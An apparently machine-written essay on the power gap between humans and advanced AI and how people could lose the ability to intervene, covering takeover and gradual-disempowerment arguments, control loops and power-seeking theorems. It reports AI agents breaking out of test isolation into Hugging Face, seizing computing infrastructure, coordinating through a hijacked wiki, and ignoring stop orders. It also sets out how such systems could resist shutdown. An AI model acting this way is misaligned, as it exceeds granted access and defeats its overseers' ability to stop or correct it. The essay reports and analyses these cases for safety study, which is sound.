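# Power asymmetry between humans and advanced AI, and the loss of human capacity to intervene

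## What it means for humans to lose the power to intervene

A power asymmetry is a large gap between two parties in speed, knowledge, numbers, resources or position that lets one decide what happens to the other, but not the reverse. If AI systems became the stronger party, people might lose their capacity to intervene, meaning the practical ability to notice harm, decide to act, carry out the action and keep the correction in force. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that anyone who uses a machine "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere once we have started it" had better be sure they have given it the right purpose.

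The warning applies when a machine has a badly chosen purpose and nobody can stop it. If people can still intervene, they can limit the damage, and if the purpose is right, even a machine that nobody can stop does no damage.

Wiener argued that people can lose control of a machine because it acts faster than they do, even if it is no cleverer than its makers. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall, however good the brakes are. He also saw that people can have the power to stop a machine but lack the information to use it. He compared this to ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand because he has no sense of where his limbs are. In his industrial example, a bottle factory is set to maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that he should have halted production six months earlier.

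People who build a machine may still be unable to change it in time. Wiener granted that people might in principle eventually understand any machine, but this could happen long after the machine had finished. He noted that the learning programs of his day could beat the person who had programmed them at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He also remarked that a master wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but nobody can be completely both. This remark anticipates what AI researchers now call corrigibility, an AI system's acceptance of correction and shutdown even where its goals give it a reason to resist.

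The AI systems now in question are mostly agents, which plan and carry out many steps towards a goal, using software tools, with little human direction. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* gives the examples of reading e-mail, browsing the web, writing code and operating other programs. An agent can fail as any software does, because it lacks knowledge or makes a mistake. It can also be misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what the people responsible for it intend. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, drew this distinction in September 2026, according to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. A more capable version often fixes ordinary errors, but it can make matters worse when the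 system is misaligned, because better planning may simply make it more effective at pursuing the wrong goal. Somebody therefore has to change the goal or stop the system.

### Power over and power to

Arguments about AI often conflate two senses of power, which the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024). "Power over" someone is, roughly, the ability to get them to do what they would not otherwise do, while "power to" is the capacity to do a broad range of things. Humans will not necessarily lose power if AI systems gain it. The claim that AI systems will gain power concerns "power to", but one party's gain is another's loss only for "power over". A researcher who cures cancer, for example, gains a great deal of power to do things, and so do her patients. Even power over people need not harm them. A good basketball coach decides how the team trains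 and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. Bales reserves "domination" for illegitimate power over others.

The argument that powerful AI would leave humans powerless needs further premises, and Bales offers several candidates. AI systems might take limited resources, use their abilities to make the world less hospitable to people, or seek power over people, either to direct human labour or to prevent anyone from shutting them down. The last possibility directly concerns the human capacity to intervene, since anyone who can switch a system off is an obstacle to whatever it pursues.

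Bales has doubts about the whole chain, and guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably. Trade might secure human labour at less risk than force would. A sufficiently advanced system would also gain little from human work and face little threat from human resistance, so this motive would apply only to systems of intermediate capability. That limit is less reassuring than it looks, because humans cannot stop a system that their resistance does not threaten, whatever its motives.

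*Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) describes three ways one party can exercise power over another, using the characters Alice and Bob. Alice can act directly on Bob's interests, for instance by breaking his arm. She can alter his options by penalizing a choice, as when she threatens to have his arm broken unless he hands over his firm's secrets, or by removing one, as when she hacks his computer so that he can no longer protect the secrets by staying silent. She can also change his beliefs and desires, perhaps by persuading him that disclosure would serve the public. Automated systems already do versions of all three. Software allocates housing and visas, a leased car can disable itself after a missed payment, and search engines and recommendation systems influence what billions of people believe.

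Enforcement makes an outcome happen whether or not the people affected agree, and it works in the first two ways. Norm shaping changes what people regard as normal, acceptable or worth objecting to, and it works in the third. The driver of the disabled car knows that something has happened to him and may be furious about it, but someone whose standards have shifted may have no complaint.

Lazar also measures power by its degree (how large and robust its effects are), scope (how much of a person's life it reaches) and concentration (how many people a single party has power over). A tiny effect on each person can matter a lot in total. For example, shifting each voter by a fraction of a per cent would settle an election in an evenly divided country.

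### Five kinds of asymmetry, and who benefits

The gap between people and AI systems can open along any of five dimensions, and today's systems show at least a small example of each.

- Speed. On 28 July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers from agents it was testing, and within an hour it had terminated the runs and isolated the machines, according to an op-ed, Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*. For a human organisation that is quick. Software can execute an enormous number of commands in an hour.
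- Knowledge. Advertising systems build a profile of each person from traces left across apps and websites, Lazar notes, and learn which wording works on similar people by running trials on a public that does not know about them. The person on the other side sees an advertisement.
- Numbers. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the AI platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, a count given in dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.
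- Resources. Bankr is a digital wallet whose AI assistant carries out transactions on command. In May 2026 an attacker sent it a token that unlocked higher permissions and got away with about $175,000, as Il Foglio's *How AI agents end up running amok (humans are to blame)* (2026) recounts. The sum is modest, but the software already had the authority to spend it.
- Position. Courts in several parts of the United States have used COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, to inform bail decisions. Lazar's point about it is that one company's choice between definitions of fairness carries over into thousands of cases.

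Bales expects the dimensions to compound. On this view, AI systems that outnumber people, outperform them in many domains and are embedded in military and economic institutions could seize more power if they tried, at least if they could coordinate.

In the wallet and bail examples, the party that gained was human, a thief in one case and a company in the other. People holding power through AI is different from AI systems holding power themselves. Under Lazar's test, an AI system holds power if it can substantially affect somebody, it is able to do otherwise, and no other agent effectively controls it. If designers or operators do have effective control, they hold the power and the system is a tool. The test does not require consciousness. Lazar thinks that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude already exercise power over their users, which is hard to reconcile with his third condition because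 their developers can retrain or withdraw them.

Some cases are borderline. In a hacking campaign that the AI company Anthropic described in 2025, AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical operations, but humans picked the targets, so they clearly held the power. Il Foglio also mentions a session observed by the security team Unit 42, in which a model failed to exploit one weakness, rated the target as poor and looked for a better one, though no human had asked it to.

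In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, the critic Eryk Salvaggio (2026) objects to treating AI systems as actors. He complains that the UN panel's preliminary report defines AI without reference to the humans behind it, and he prefers a line in the same report that traces harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment. He seems right about responsibility, since people build, buy and switch on these systems. But people can be responsible for a system they don't control, and a minister may be fully answerable for one she cannot stop. The remedy also depends on whether anyone is in control. If people use AI to rule, the affected public needs courts, elections or some other way to constrain them, but winning an election does not help much if nobody effectively controls the system.

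### The four steps of an intervention

An invented case illustrates the steps. A country pays its pensions, disability support and unemployment benefit through one national agency, where AI agents do nearly all the work, including checking who qualifies, sending the money, looking for fraud and answering complaints. Nine million people depend on the payments. The ministry has told the agents to reduce the rate of mistaken payments, and one spring they begin closing cases whose paperwork is hard to verify, since a closed case cannot produce a mistaken payment. Tens of thousands of people who qualify lose all the money they were receiving, which they need for rent and groceries. As in Wiener's bottle factory, the harm comes from machines pursuing the target they were given.

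A problem can be corrected only if someone with the power to act notices it. The people who lose their income know at once, but they complain to the agency, whose agents mark the complaints as resolved. The minister has the authority to intervene, but she sees a falling error rate on her screen and doesn't know that anything is wrong.

Next she must decide whether to intervene. Most of her evidence comes from the system under suspicion, and her lawyers want to know which rule it broke. It is also reasonable to hesitate because a complete stop would delay payments to the millions of people the agents are paying correctly.

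Then her officials must carry the decision out, which is hard even on a small scale. Il Foglio reports that in February 2026 Summer Yue, who heads alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an agent to suggest changes to her inbox and wait for her approval. The agent deleted hundreds of messages, and the stop orders she sent from her phone had no effect, so she had to rush to her computer to shut the process down. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's digest, reports that on 20 September 2026 an automated kill switch failed and a model kept running for more than two hours before engineers stopped it manually. Il Foglio also cites a Kiteworks finding that 60 per cent of organisations do not know how to stop a misbehaving agent quickly. Kiteworks sells data-security products, so the figure deserves some caution, but Yue's experience makes it plausible.

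Finally, the correction has to stay in force. If the minister's officials reopen the cases but the agents still have the same target, the agents may close the same cases again under a different rule, or the backlog may grow so long that the ministry quietly restores the old settings. A hypothetical in Eurasia Review shows how a stop order can fail to hold across a whole system. An operator suspends an AI system's authority to redirect military shipments, and the main screen confirms the order, but a subordinate agent keeps issuing changes through a separate service. The operator is back at the first step but doesn't know it, because the screen has confirmed the order.

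In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) use control theory to reach nearly the same division. Their control loop consists of sensing, decision-making and intervention, repeated until the system reaches its goal. Sensing can fail by relying on indicators that lag behind events, decision-making can stall, and an intervention can come at the wrong moment. The repetition covers much of what "keep in force" means here, but we treat that fourth step separately because a correction can work fully at first and still not last.

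An intervention fails if any one of its steps fails. It can also fail when every step succeeds, if noticing, deciding and acting together take longer than the harm takes to become irreversible. The two forms of power over people tend to affect different steps. Norm shaping mostly affects noticing and deciding, because people who regard the cut-offs as normal see nothing to correct. Enforcement mostly affects the later steps, by locking officials out or penalising those who try to intervene.

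### Loss of control and its degrees

The UN panel defines loss of control as a situation in which humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or ..." in its announcement of its brief on the Hugging Face breach, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). By this definition, a stop button that works four times out of five does not amount to control. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, names three conditions that could produce such a situation: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. According to the panel's page on *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the brief does not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. The panel declines to treat that uncertainty as a sign of safety.

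A definition of this kind lumps a runaway e-mail assistant together with the end of civilisation. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, therefore grades the cases. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, placed 12 concrete scenarios from the literature on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how difficult it is to interrupt the course of the harm. They distinguish three degrees:

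- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. It stays below the economic threshold that the US government uses for national-level events.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering. Containing it is difficult, and possibly very costly, but people can still do it.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent. The case they have in mind is human extinction.

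The boundaries are deliberately inexact. On this scale, Yue's inbox is a deviation. The benefits agency starts as one and could become a bounded loss of control if the cut-offs spread and the ministry had no other way to pay people. A version in which everyone survives but nobody can ever again correct the agency is much harder to place, because it would have the highest possible persistence but only middling severity, well short of extinction. Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment from their scope because it is so uncertain. That is reasonable for a manual on emergency preparedness, but it leaves out the outcome that matters most for the question of whether people can still intervene.

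Definitions of loss of control differ mainly on whether control can be regained. Among those that Stix and colleagues collect, the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", and the International AI Safety Report has the same requirement. The Gladstone Action Plan, a policy document, describes a system that escapes all human efforts to contain its impact. The definition in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply that the loss is irreversible. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has a more permissive definition, which would include a system that deviates from its operators' rules or operates beyond its intended scope. The definitions also differ on how capable the system must be. Some researchers reserve the term for superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart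 Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine".

Whether loss of control has already happened depends heavily on the definition, so people can disagree about it without either side being wrong about the facts. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes Russell as saying in November 2026 that "significant loss of control events" were already under way. He has a good case under the UN panel's definition, since a system that engineers stop in its second week may have been beyond reliable control in its first. Under the Singapore definition, an incident does not qualify if people contained it by a route they could see all along.

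Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which makes it relative to a person or group and to a level of goal. People can therefore lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. In the benefits agency, a claimant who cannot pay her rent has lost control of something that matters to her in the first week, while the minister may still be able to halt the whole operation. The op-ed in Eurasia Review adds that accountable people must be able to prevent, interrupt or contain the unauthorised actions within the time that the task allows. By that standard, a repair that takes the ministry two years restores its control over the agency but comes far too late to save the claimant's tenancy.

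## How AI systems could come to hold concentrated control

People could hand power to AI systems a piece at a time, as in the hypothetical benefits agency, where a ministry gave AI agents the work and the agents ended up deciding who could pay the rent. AI systems could also take power against people's will. Or a small group of people could use AI to gather power and later find that they cannot take it back from the systems they relied on. These routes can overlap, since a society that has already handed over a good deal of power would be easier to overpower.

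### Handing control over

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve human needs fairly well. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. They also steer them without trying, because the systems need human work and thought to run. A firm has to pay its workers, and the workers spend their wages on things they want. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, so it cannot antagonise all of them at once. Kulveit and colleagues think the unintended influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because it has always been present.

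They argue that people could lose control without any AI system seeking power. If AI systems do the work and the thinking, the economy, the state and the culture rely less on people, and both kinds of human influence weaken. Outcomes can then drift away from what people want. Where a market or a government already rewards something harmful, AI systems may pursue the reward more effectively than people did. Drift in one sphere also worsens drift in the others. In the final stage of the argument, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and they may struggle even to feed themselves.

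Competition encourages firms to delegate decisions to AI systems, and each decision to delegate can be sensible for whoever makes it. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision spends more on wages and acts more slowly than a rival that lets AI systems choose suppliers and move money. Training a human expert takes years, but a trained AI system can be copied and needs only computing power to run. Employers also owe their human staff minimum wages, safe conditions and social security contributions, and few comparable rules apply to AI labour. Firms and students who expect AI to take over a job stop investing in the human skill, which makes AI the better choice sooner. States are under similar pressure from rival states.

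Wages have made up about 60 per cent of US output for over a century, through electrification and the arrival of computers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could break this pattern, because earlier machines automated narrow tasks and left people the more complicated ones, whereas AI could compete across nearly all cognitive work. Their whole argument depends on this prediction about the technology. If people stay better than AI at a large share of jobs, they keep their wages and their bargaining power.

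If the prediction holds, the loss could be relative or absolute. In a relative loss, people may grow richer through shares or public payments while making a shrinking share of the decisions. In an absolute loss, AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The relative loss may be harder to stop early, because rising incomes would hide it.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a state that taxes AI profits could come to resemble one that lives on oil revenue. A government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them. Automating the police and the army would also remove the people who can refuse an order. In culture, harmful ideas have so far needed people to hold and spread them, so a creed that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and read could keep such a creed going without human followers.

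Feedback between the three spheres makes repair difficult. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, which brings them lighter regulation and further profits. If a government responds by taxing them to pay every citizen an income, it replaces the lost wages but leaves citizens dependent on a state that no longer needs their work. A person cut off by mistake would then have no other income and no way to protest by going on strike.

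The argument from competition has a gap, because governments have often bound all competitors at once, for instance by limiting working hours, so that no firm lost by complying. A similar rule could require human approval for certain decisions. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that rival states would still compete and that companies would lobby against the rule. They may be right, but people have overcome such obstacles before. Their statement that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process describes the state of ideas in early 2025 and does not prove that no plan exists.

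### How much people have delegated so far

The most detailed measurements come from Anthropic, which in September 2026 published an index of how much of its own AI research and development its model Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which the research organisation Epoch AI developed. It runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent, and was fully autonomous in none of the areas Anthropic measured.

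About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The company has also delegated much of their supervision to automated systems. One monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and in August it blocked more than 20,000 decisions, or about one in 47,000. A separate system reviews the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. Around 50 cases a week reach a human, roughly one for every 2,000 flagged transcripts.

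Human input still slows the work, however. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for it, even though their working hours overtook those of the human staff in March 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck. This is good evidence that people at Anthropic still make decisions, but a company in a race has most reason to cut the steps where work waits for people.

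NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports that the share of juniors among the company's new technical staff fell from 27 to 9 per cent, although the company tripled in size in a year and technical hiring grew overall. This resembles the falling investment in human skill that Kulveit and colleagues predicted. Junior engineers usually learn to judge code by writing it, so a company that trains fewer of them now may have fewer competent reviewers later.

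Delegation on this scale appears to speed up AI development. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic between August and October 2026. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's estimate that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. Readers cannot verify much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

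Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that there is no standard method for measurements like the index, and that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to assess AI-generated work. Anthropic is also an unusual workplace, because many of its staff build the product they use. The picture is more mixed in Anthropic's interviews with 58 of its customers, summarised in HeadTopics' Japanese article *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており*. Two had cut jobs because of AI, about two thirds had hired fewer people because of it, and ten had hired more. Five had dismissed employees who refused to use it. That is a small number, and all 58 are paying customers of an AI company, but the pressure in those five firms is the kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which employees who resist delegating work to AI lose their jobs to people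 who don't.

### Taking control

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic account of an AI takeover in *Superintelligence* (2014). It centers on a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world. In his scenario, human researchers first build an AI system that is good at designing AI. The system improves itself, and each improvement makes it better at making the next one. It becomes highly skilled at strategy, hacking and persuasion, and it conceals its aims until it is strong enough to act openly without people being able to stop it.

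Much of this depends on how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Competing technology projects are often a few months to a few years apart, so if the climb takes days, the leader finishes before anyone else has started it. If it takes a decade, several projects advance together and other people have time to react. METR's estimate of 1.9 is well short of an explosion, but it does suggest that the feedback Bostrom described has begun, with human researchers still part of the process.

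Joe Carlsmith, also a philosopher, broke the case for catastrophe into premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He gave each one a probability, on the assumption that those before it were true, with 2070 as the time limit:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what holding power would allow them to do (65 per cent).
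2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems (80 per cent).
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway (40 per cent).
4. Some of the deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together they cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65 per cent).
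5. This grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost its power (40 per cent).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

Multiplying the six figures gives about 5 per cent, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. The figures are personal judgements, so the argument is most useful for its structure, which lets doubters identify the premises they dispute. Someone who now regards the first two premises as settled gets about 10 per cent from his remaining numbers. Bales's doubt that AI systems would seek power insatiably counts against the fifth premise, since a system with modest aims might cause great damage without coming close to ruling everyone. Much of the technical dispute concerns the third premise, and the next section examines formal results on power-seeking that bear on it. A low total would not rule out gradual disempowerment,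 because that argument does not depend on AI systems seeking power.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'*). A botnet is a network of hijacked computers under a single controller. Amodei put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. He based his warning on the break-in at Hugging Face, whose economic cost was minimal. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*, he believes that a more capable swarm with a similar degree of misalignment could have caused a catastrophe.

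A persistent botnet could retake machines after their owners cleaned them, so no correction would last. Even so, a botnet across the whole internet would not amount to a decisive strategic advantage. Armies, courts and networks with no outside connection would still exist, although the people running them would have to organise their response without the internet. The timing is an extrapolation, and Amodei called it a worry. The 2026 International AI Safety Report is more cautious. According to the Korea Times' *AI industry debate*, it found that some of the abilities needed for a loss of control are beginning to appear, but that today's systems are not yet capable enough to cause one.

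Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, goes further than Amodei. By a takeover he means that AI systems would run things on Earth as humans do now, and that even a president could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) gives roughly even odds of a takeover if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He admits that no quantitative model or record of comparable events supports any particular number. He also holds that the Hugging Face break-in went nearly as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Those exceptions are very large, but they suggest that the remaining distance has more to do with what such systems pursue than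 with whether they can break out and work together.

### Gathering control and failing to get it back

A few people might use AI to rule everyone else. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Routes that depend only on the leader of an AI company have a lower combined chance, about 8 per cent, mainly because the company would have to overcome its own government. The figures combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. nonplus assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend.

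If the second assumption fails, the same events end differently. A ruler has always needed officials and soldiers, any of whom might refuse orders. AI systems could let him do without them, and a later section covers coups of this kind. But he would then have no officials or soldiers to help him against the systems. He would depend on the systems for information, and if he switched them off, he would lose his hold on the country and perhaps the services that keep it fed. He could hardly ask outsiders for help, because they would be glad to see him fall. Under Lazar's test of whether another agent effectively controls the system, the power would no longer be his.

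Egypt's medieval sultans faced a human version of this problem. They bought slave soldiers, the Mamluks, partly because men without local ties seemed more dependable than free troops. In 1250 the Mamluks killed the sultan, and they soon took the throne themselves. The Mamluks were people with their own ambitions, so the case does not show that AI systems would do the same. But it helps explain why a ruler might make the mistake of depending on a force that could overthrow him, since each soldier he bought made him stronger until they revolted.

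Outsiders might not notice that the ruler had lost his means of intervening, because he would still sign the orders. His subjects would have lost theirs long before.

### Why millions of copies can act like one power

The power of thirty thousand AI agents can be concentrated if they are all copies of one model. The copies run as separate processes but share the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. If training has left a flaw in the weights, every copy has it.

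A human workforce is a better check on unlawful orders than many copies of one AI model, because someone in it is more likely to object. If 100 officials each have an independent 5 per cent chance of objecting to an unlawful order, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. If 100 copies of a model each have the same 5 per cent chance but all respond alike, the chance stays at 5 per cent. A benefits agency may once have employed thousands of caseworkers, some of whom would have refused to close the files of people who plainly qualified, but the AI agents that replaced them close all of those files.

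Real copies fall somewhere between these extremes, because they work on different tasks and see different information. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI attributed mainly to a single internal model, gives some idea of where. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, yet about 700 of the 1,200 or so joined the attack, as Franzen reports. They divided the work and shared what they found. Some ran experiments that put their own test scores at risk because the results might help the group. Shared weights therefore made cooperation easy but not universal, and the agents still needed a way to communicate.

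AI agents seem to be good at finding such channels. Agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems had earlier turned a largely dormant German programmers' wiki into a message board, leaving some 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 identities. Their operator had intended to give them read-only access to the web.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei imagines AI systems that can do anything a person can do at a computer, with more skill than the most capable humans. According to Fortune (2026), he forecasts that by about 2027 there will be enough computing power to run millions of instances of such systems. He compares them to a country of 50 million Nobel laureates, which would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. The comparison assumes that the instances would act together. Factions should be rarer among copies of one model than in a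 human country because the copies share the same training, but nobody has tested this on anything like that scale.

Ownership of the hardware is concentrated as well. The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, China has 15 per cent, and all other countries share the remaining 10, according to figures from the UN's scientific panel reported in The National. Companies in the two leading countries also develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. So far people hold this power, and its concentration could even help them to intervene, since a few owners can in principle switch off a large share of the hardware. But a system that gained control of a few operators' machines would have much of the world's capacity. Stuart Russell, quoted in Hindustan Times, says something similar happened on a small scale in July 2026, when the agents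 that had broken into Hugging Face also took over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. Governments of other countries are in a worse position. If the benefits agency is in one of those countries, its agents probably run on a foreign company's model in a foreign data centre, and the minister has no authority over either.

### Objections

If developers solve alignment, so that AI systems reliably do what people want, the systems might use their position well. The woman who lost her disability support would be better off, because she would have her own agent that knows benefits law and can file an appeal within minutes. Other AI systems could monitor governments and companies and intervene against serious abuses such as a massacre or a stolen election. People would give up some direct control, but they might get better representation than any parliament has given them.

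But her advocate can only argue her case, and somebody else decides it. If the agency's agents and her own run on the same model, they may also miss the same things. Aligning each system with its user does not settle who wins when users disagree. A company's agent that faithfully serves the company may bargain against her with a thousand times the computing power. This is why Kulveit and colleagues hold that society can drift away from human interests even while every AI system follows its instructions. If an AI system policing serious abuses could overrule governments, no government could correct its mistakes about what counts as an abuse. It would also do little about a gradual disempowerment in which nobody commits an abuse. The objection gives good reason to think that aligned AI would make a power asymmetry less harmful, but people would still rely on the goodwill of the stronger party,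 which is what "domination" means.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), question how quickly AI will spread and how much power it will gain. They compare it to electricity. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had spent decades rebuilding the buildings and reorganizing the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, and even more slowly where mistakes can kill. They also distinguish a system's capability from its power to change its surroundings, because people decide what even a highly capable system may access. They predict that people will increasingly work at directing and supervising AI. They also argue that a system which dangerously misread its instructions would fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with a major one.

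Some recent evidence supports them. Business Today reports that setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10 to 22 per cent of interactive AI sessions at Anthropic between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, which is the shift they predicted. The scarcity of job losses among Anthropic's customers also fits their view. But the share of research led by Claude rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months, so adoption can be fast where users are skilled and competition is intense. Slow adoption also does not protect against systems gaining access that nobody granted them, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did. And success in minor jobs does not prove much if a system behaves differently when the stakes are higher.

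The objection has less force against the gradual route. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on delegation continuing, which could have the same effect over forty years as over four. A slow transition would give people more time to build safeguards, but also more time to close the offices and forget the skills they would need to take the work back.

Finally, rival AI systems might hold one another in check. The leading companies are too close for any one of them to overrule the rest. In March 2026, four of them were within 25 points of one another on a leaderboard where people vote on models' answers, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Anthropic had 1,503 points and OpenAI had 1,481. On the leaderboard's chess-style scale, that 22-point gap means voters would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53 times in 100.

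The leaderboard measures which answers people like, though, and a developer might hide a more capable model for months. Small leads can also grow. If one developer is six months ahead and works at 1.9 times the old pace while its rival keeps to the old pace, after a year the lead is worth nearly 17 months of progress at the old pace. If the rival speeds up equally, the gap stays the same. A balance is possible, but it depends on the followers using AI in their research as heavily as the leader does, which pushes every developer to delegate more research to AI.

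Even a stable balance of power between AI systems might not protect people. Systems with similar training might reach agreements more easily with each other than with humans, and strong rivals can keep the peace at a weaker party's expense. In the late eighteenth century, for example, Russia, Prussia and Austria preserved a rough balance among themselves partly by dividing up Poland.

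## Why an AI system might resist correction, and what tests have found

An AI system will usually do its task better if nobody switches it off. This is true whether the task is fetching coffee or paying a country's pensions, and it does not depend on any instinct for survival. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) quotes Stuart Russell, one of its co-authors: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Retraining is also an obstacle, because a system retrained for a new goal stops working towards the old one. Money, computing power and freedom from supervision are useful for nearly any goal. Philosophers call such things instrumentally convergent, because agents with very different final goals could all have a reason to want them.

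In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) doubts that this leads to catastrophe. He separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would help with a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim. Thorstad writes that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI system might likewise have goals that compete with staying switched on, including respect for what people want.

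Much depends on which goals a system acquires in training. Designers often reward something measurable that only roughly matches what they want. In one of Thorstad's examples, an agent rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. He thinks language models are less prone to such failures because they understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o to suppose that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It declined and gave the right moral reasons. This is decent evidence that the model knows the right answer, but much weaker evidence of how a model acts halfway through a task, when stopping means leaving the work unfinished.

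### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, stated the informal argument mathematically. They modeled an agent in a Markov decision process, a simplified world with a finite number of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for being in each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the optimal policy is the one that collects the most reward over time. Turner and colleagues asked which actions are optimal for most sets of rewards, rather than for one particular set.

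They define the power of a state as, roughly, how well an agent starting there could do on average across many possible sets of rewards. In symbols, the power of state s is

(1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

where V\*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for being in s already, E is the average over reward functions, and γ is a number below 1 that measures patience. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose that each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is switched off gets whatever reward the "off" state happens to have, which averages 1/2. An agent that can settle for good in either of two states picks the better one, and the better of two such random numbers averages 2/3. More options mean more power in this sense.

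The main results come from comparing actions across every possible way of shuffling a set of rewards among the states. If one action opens up a set of futures that contains a copy of everything another action opens up, then, under certain conditions on the layout of the world, the first action is better in at least as many shuffles as it is worse. Shutdown does badly in this comparison because it is a single state that the agent can never leave. For example, a very patient agent might be able to end up permanently in any of 100 states, one of which is "off". If all 100 rewards differ, the highest lands on "off" in only 1% of shuffles, and in the other 99% the optimal policy avoids shutdown. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man. If the maze and the ghosts stay the same but what earns points changes, the best player still avoids dying under most scoring rules.

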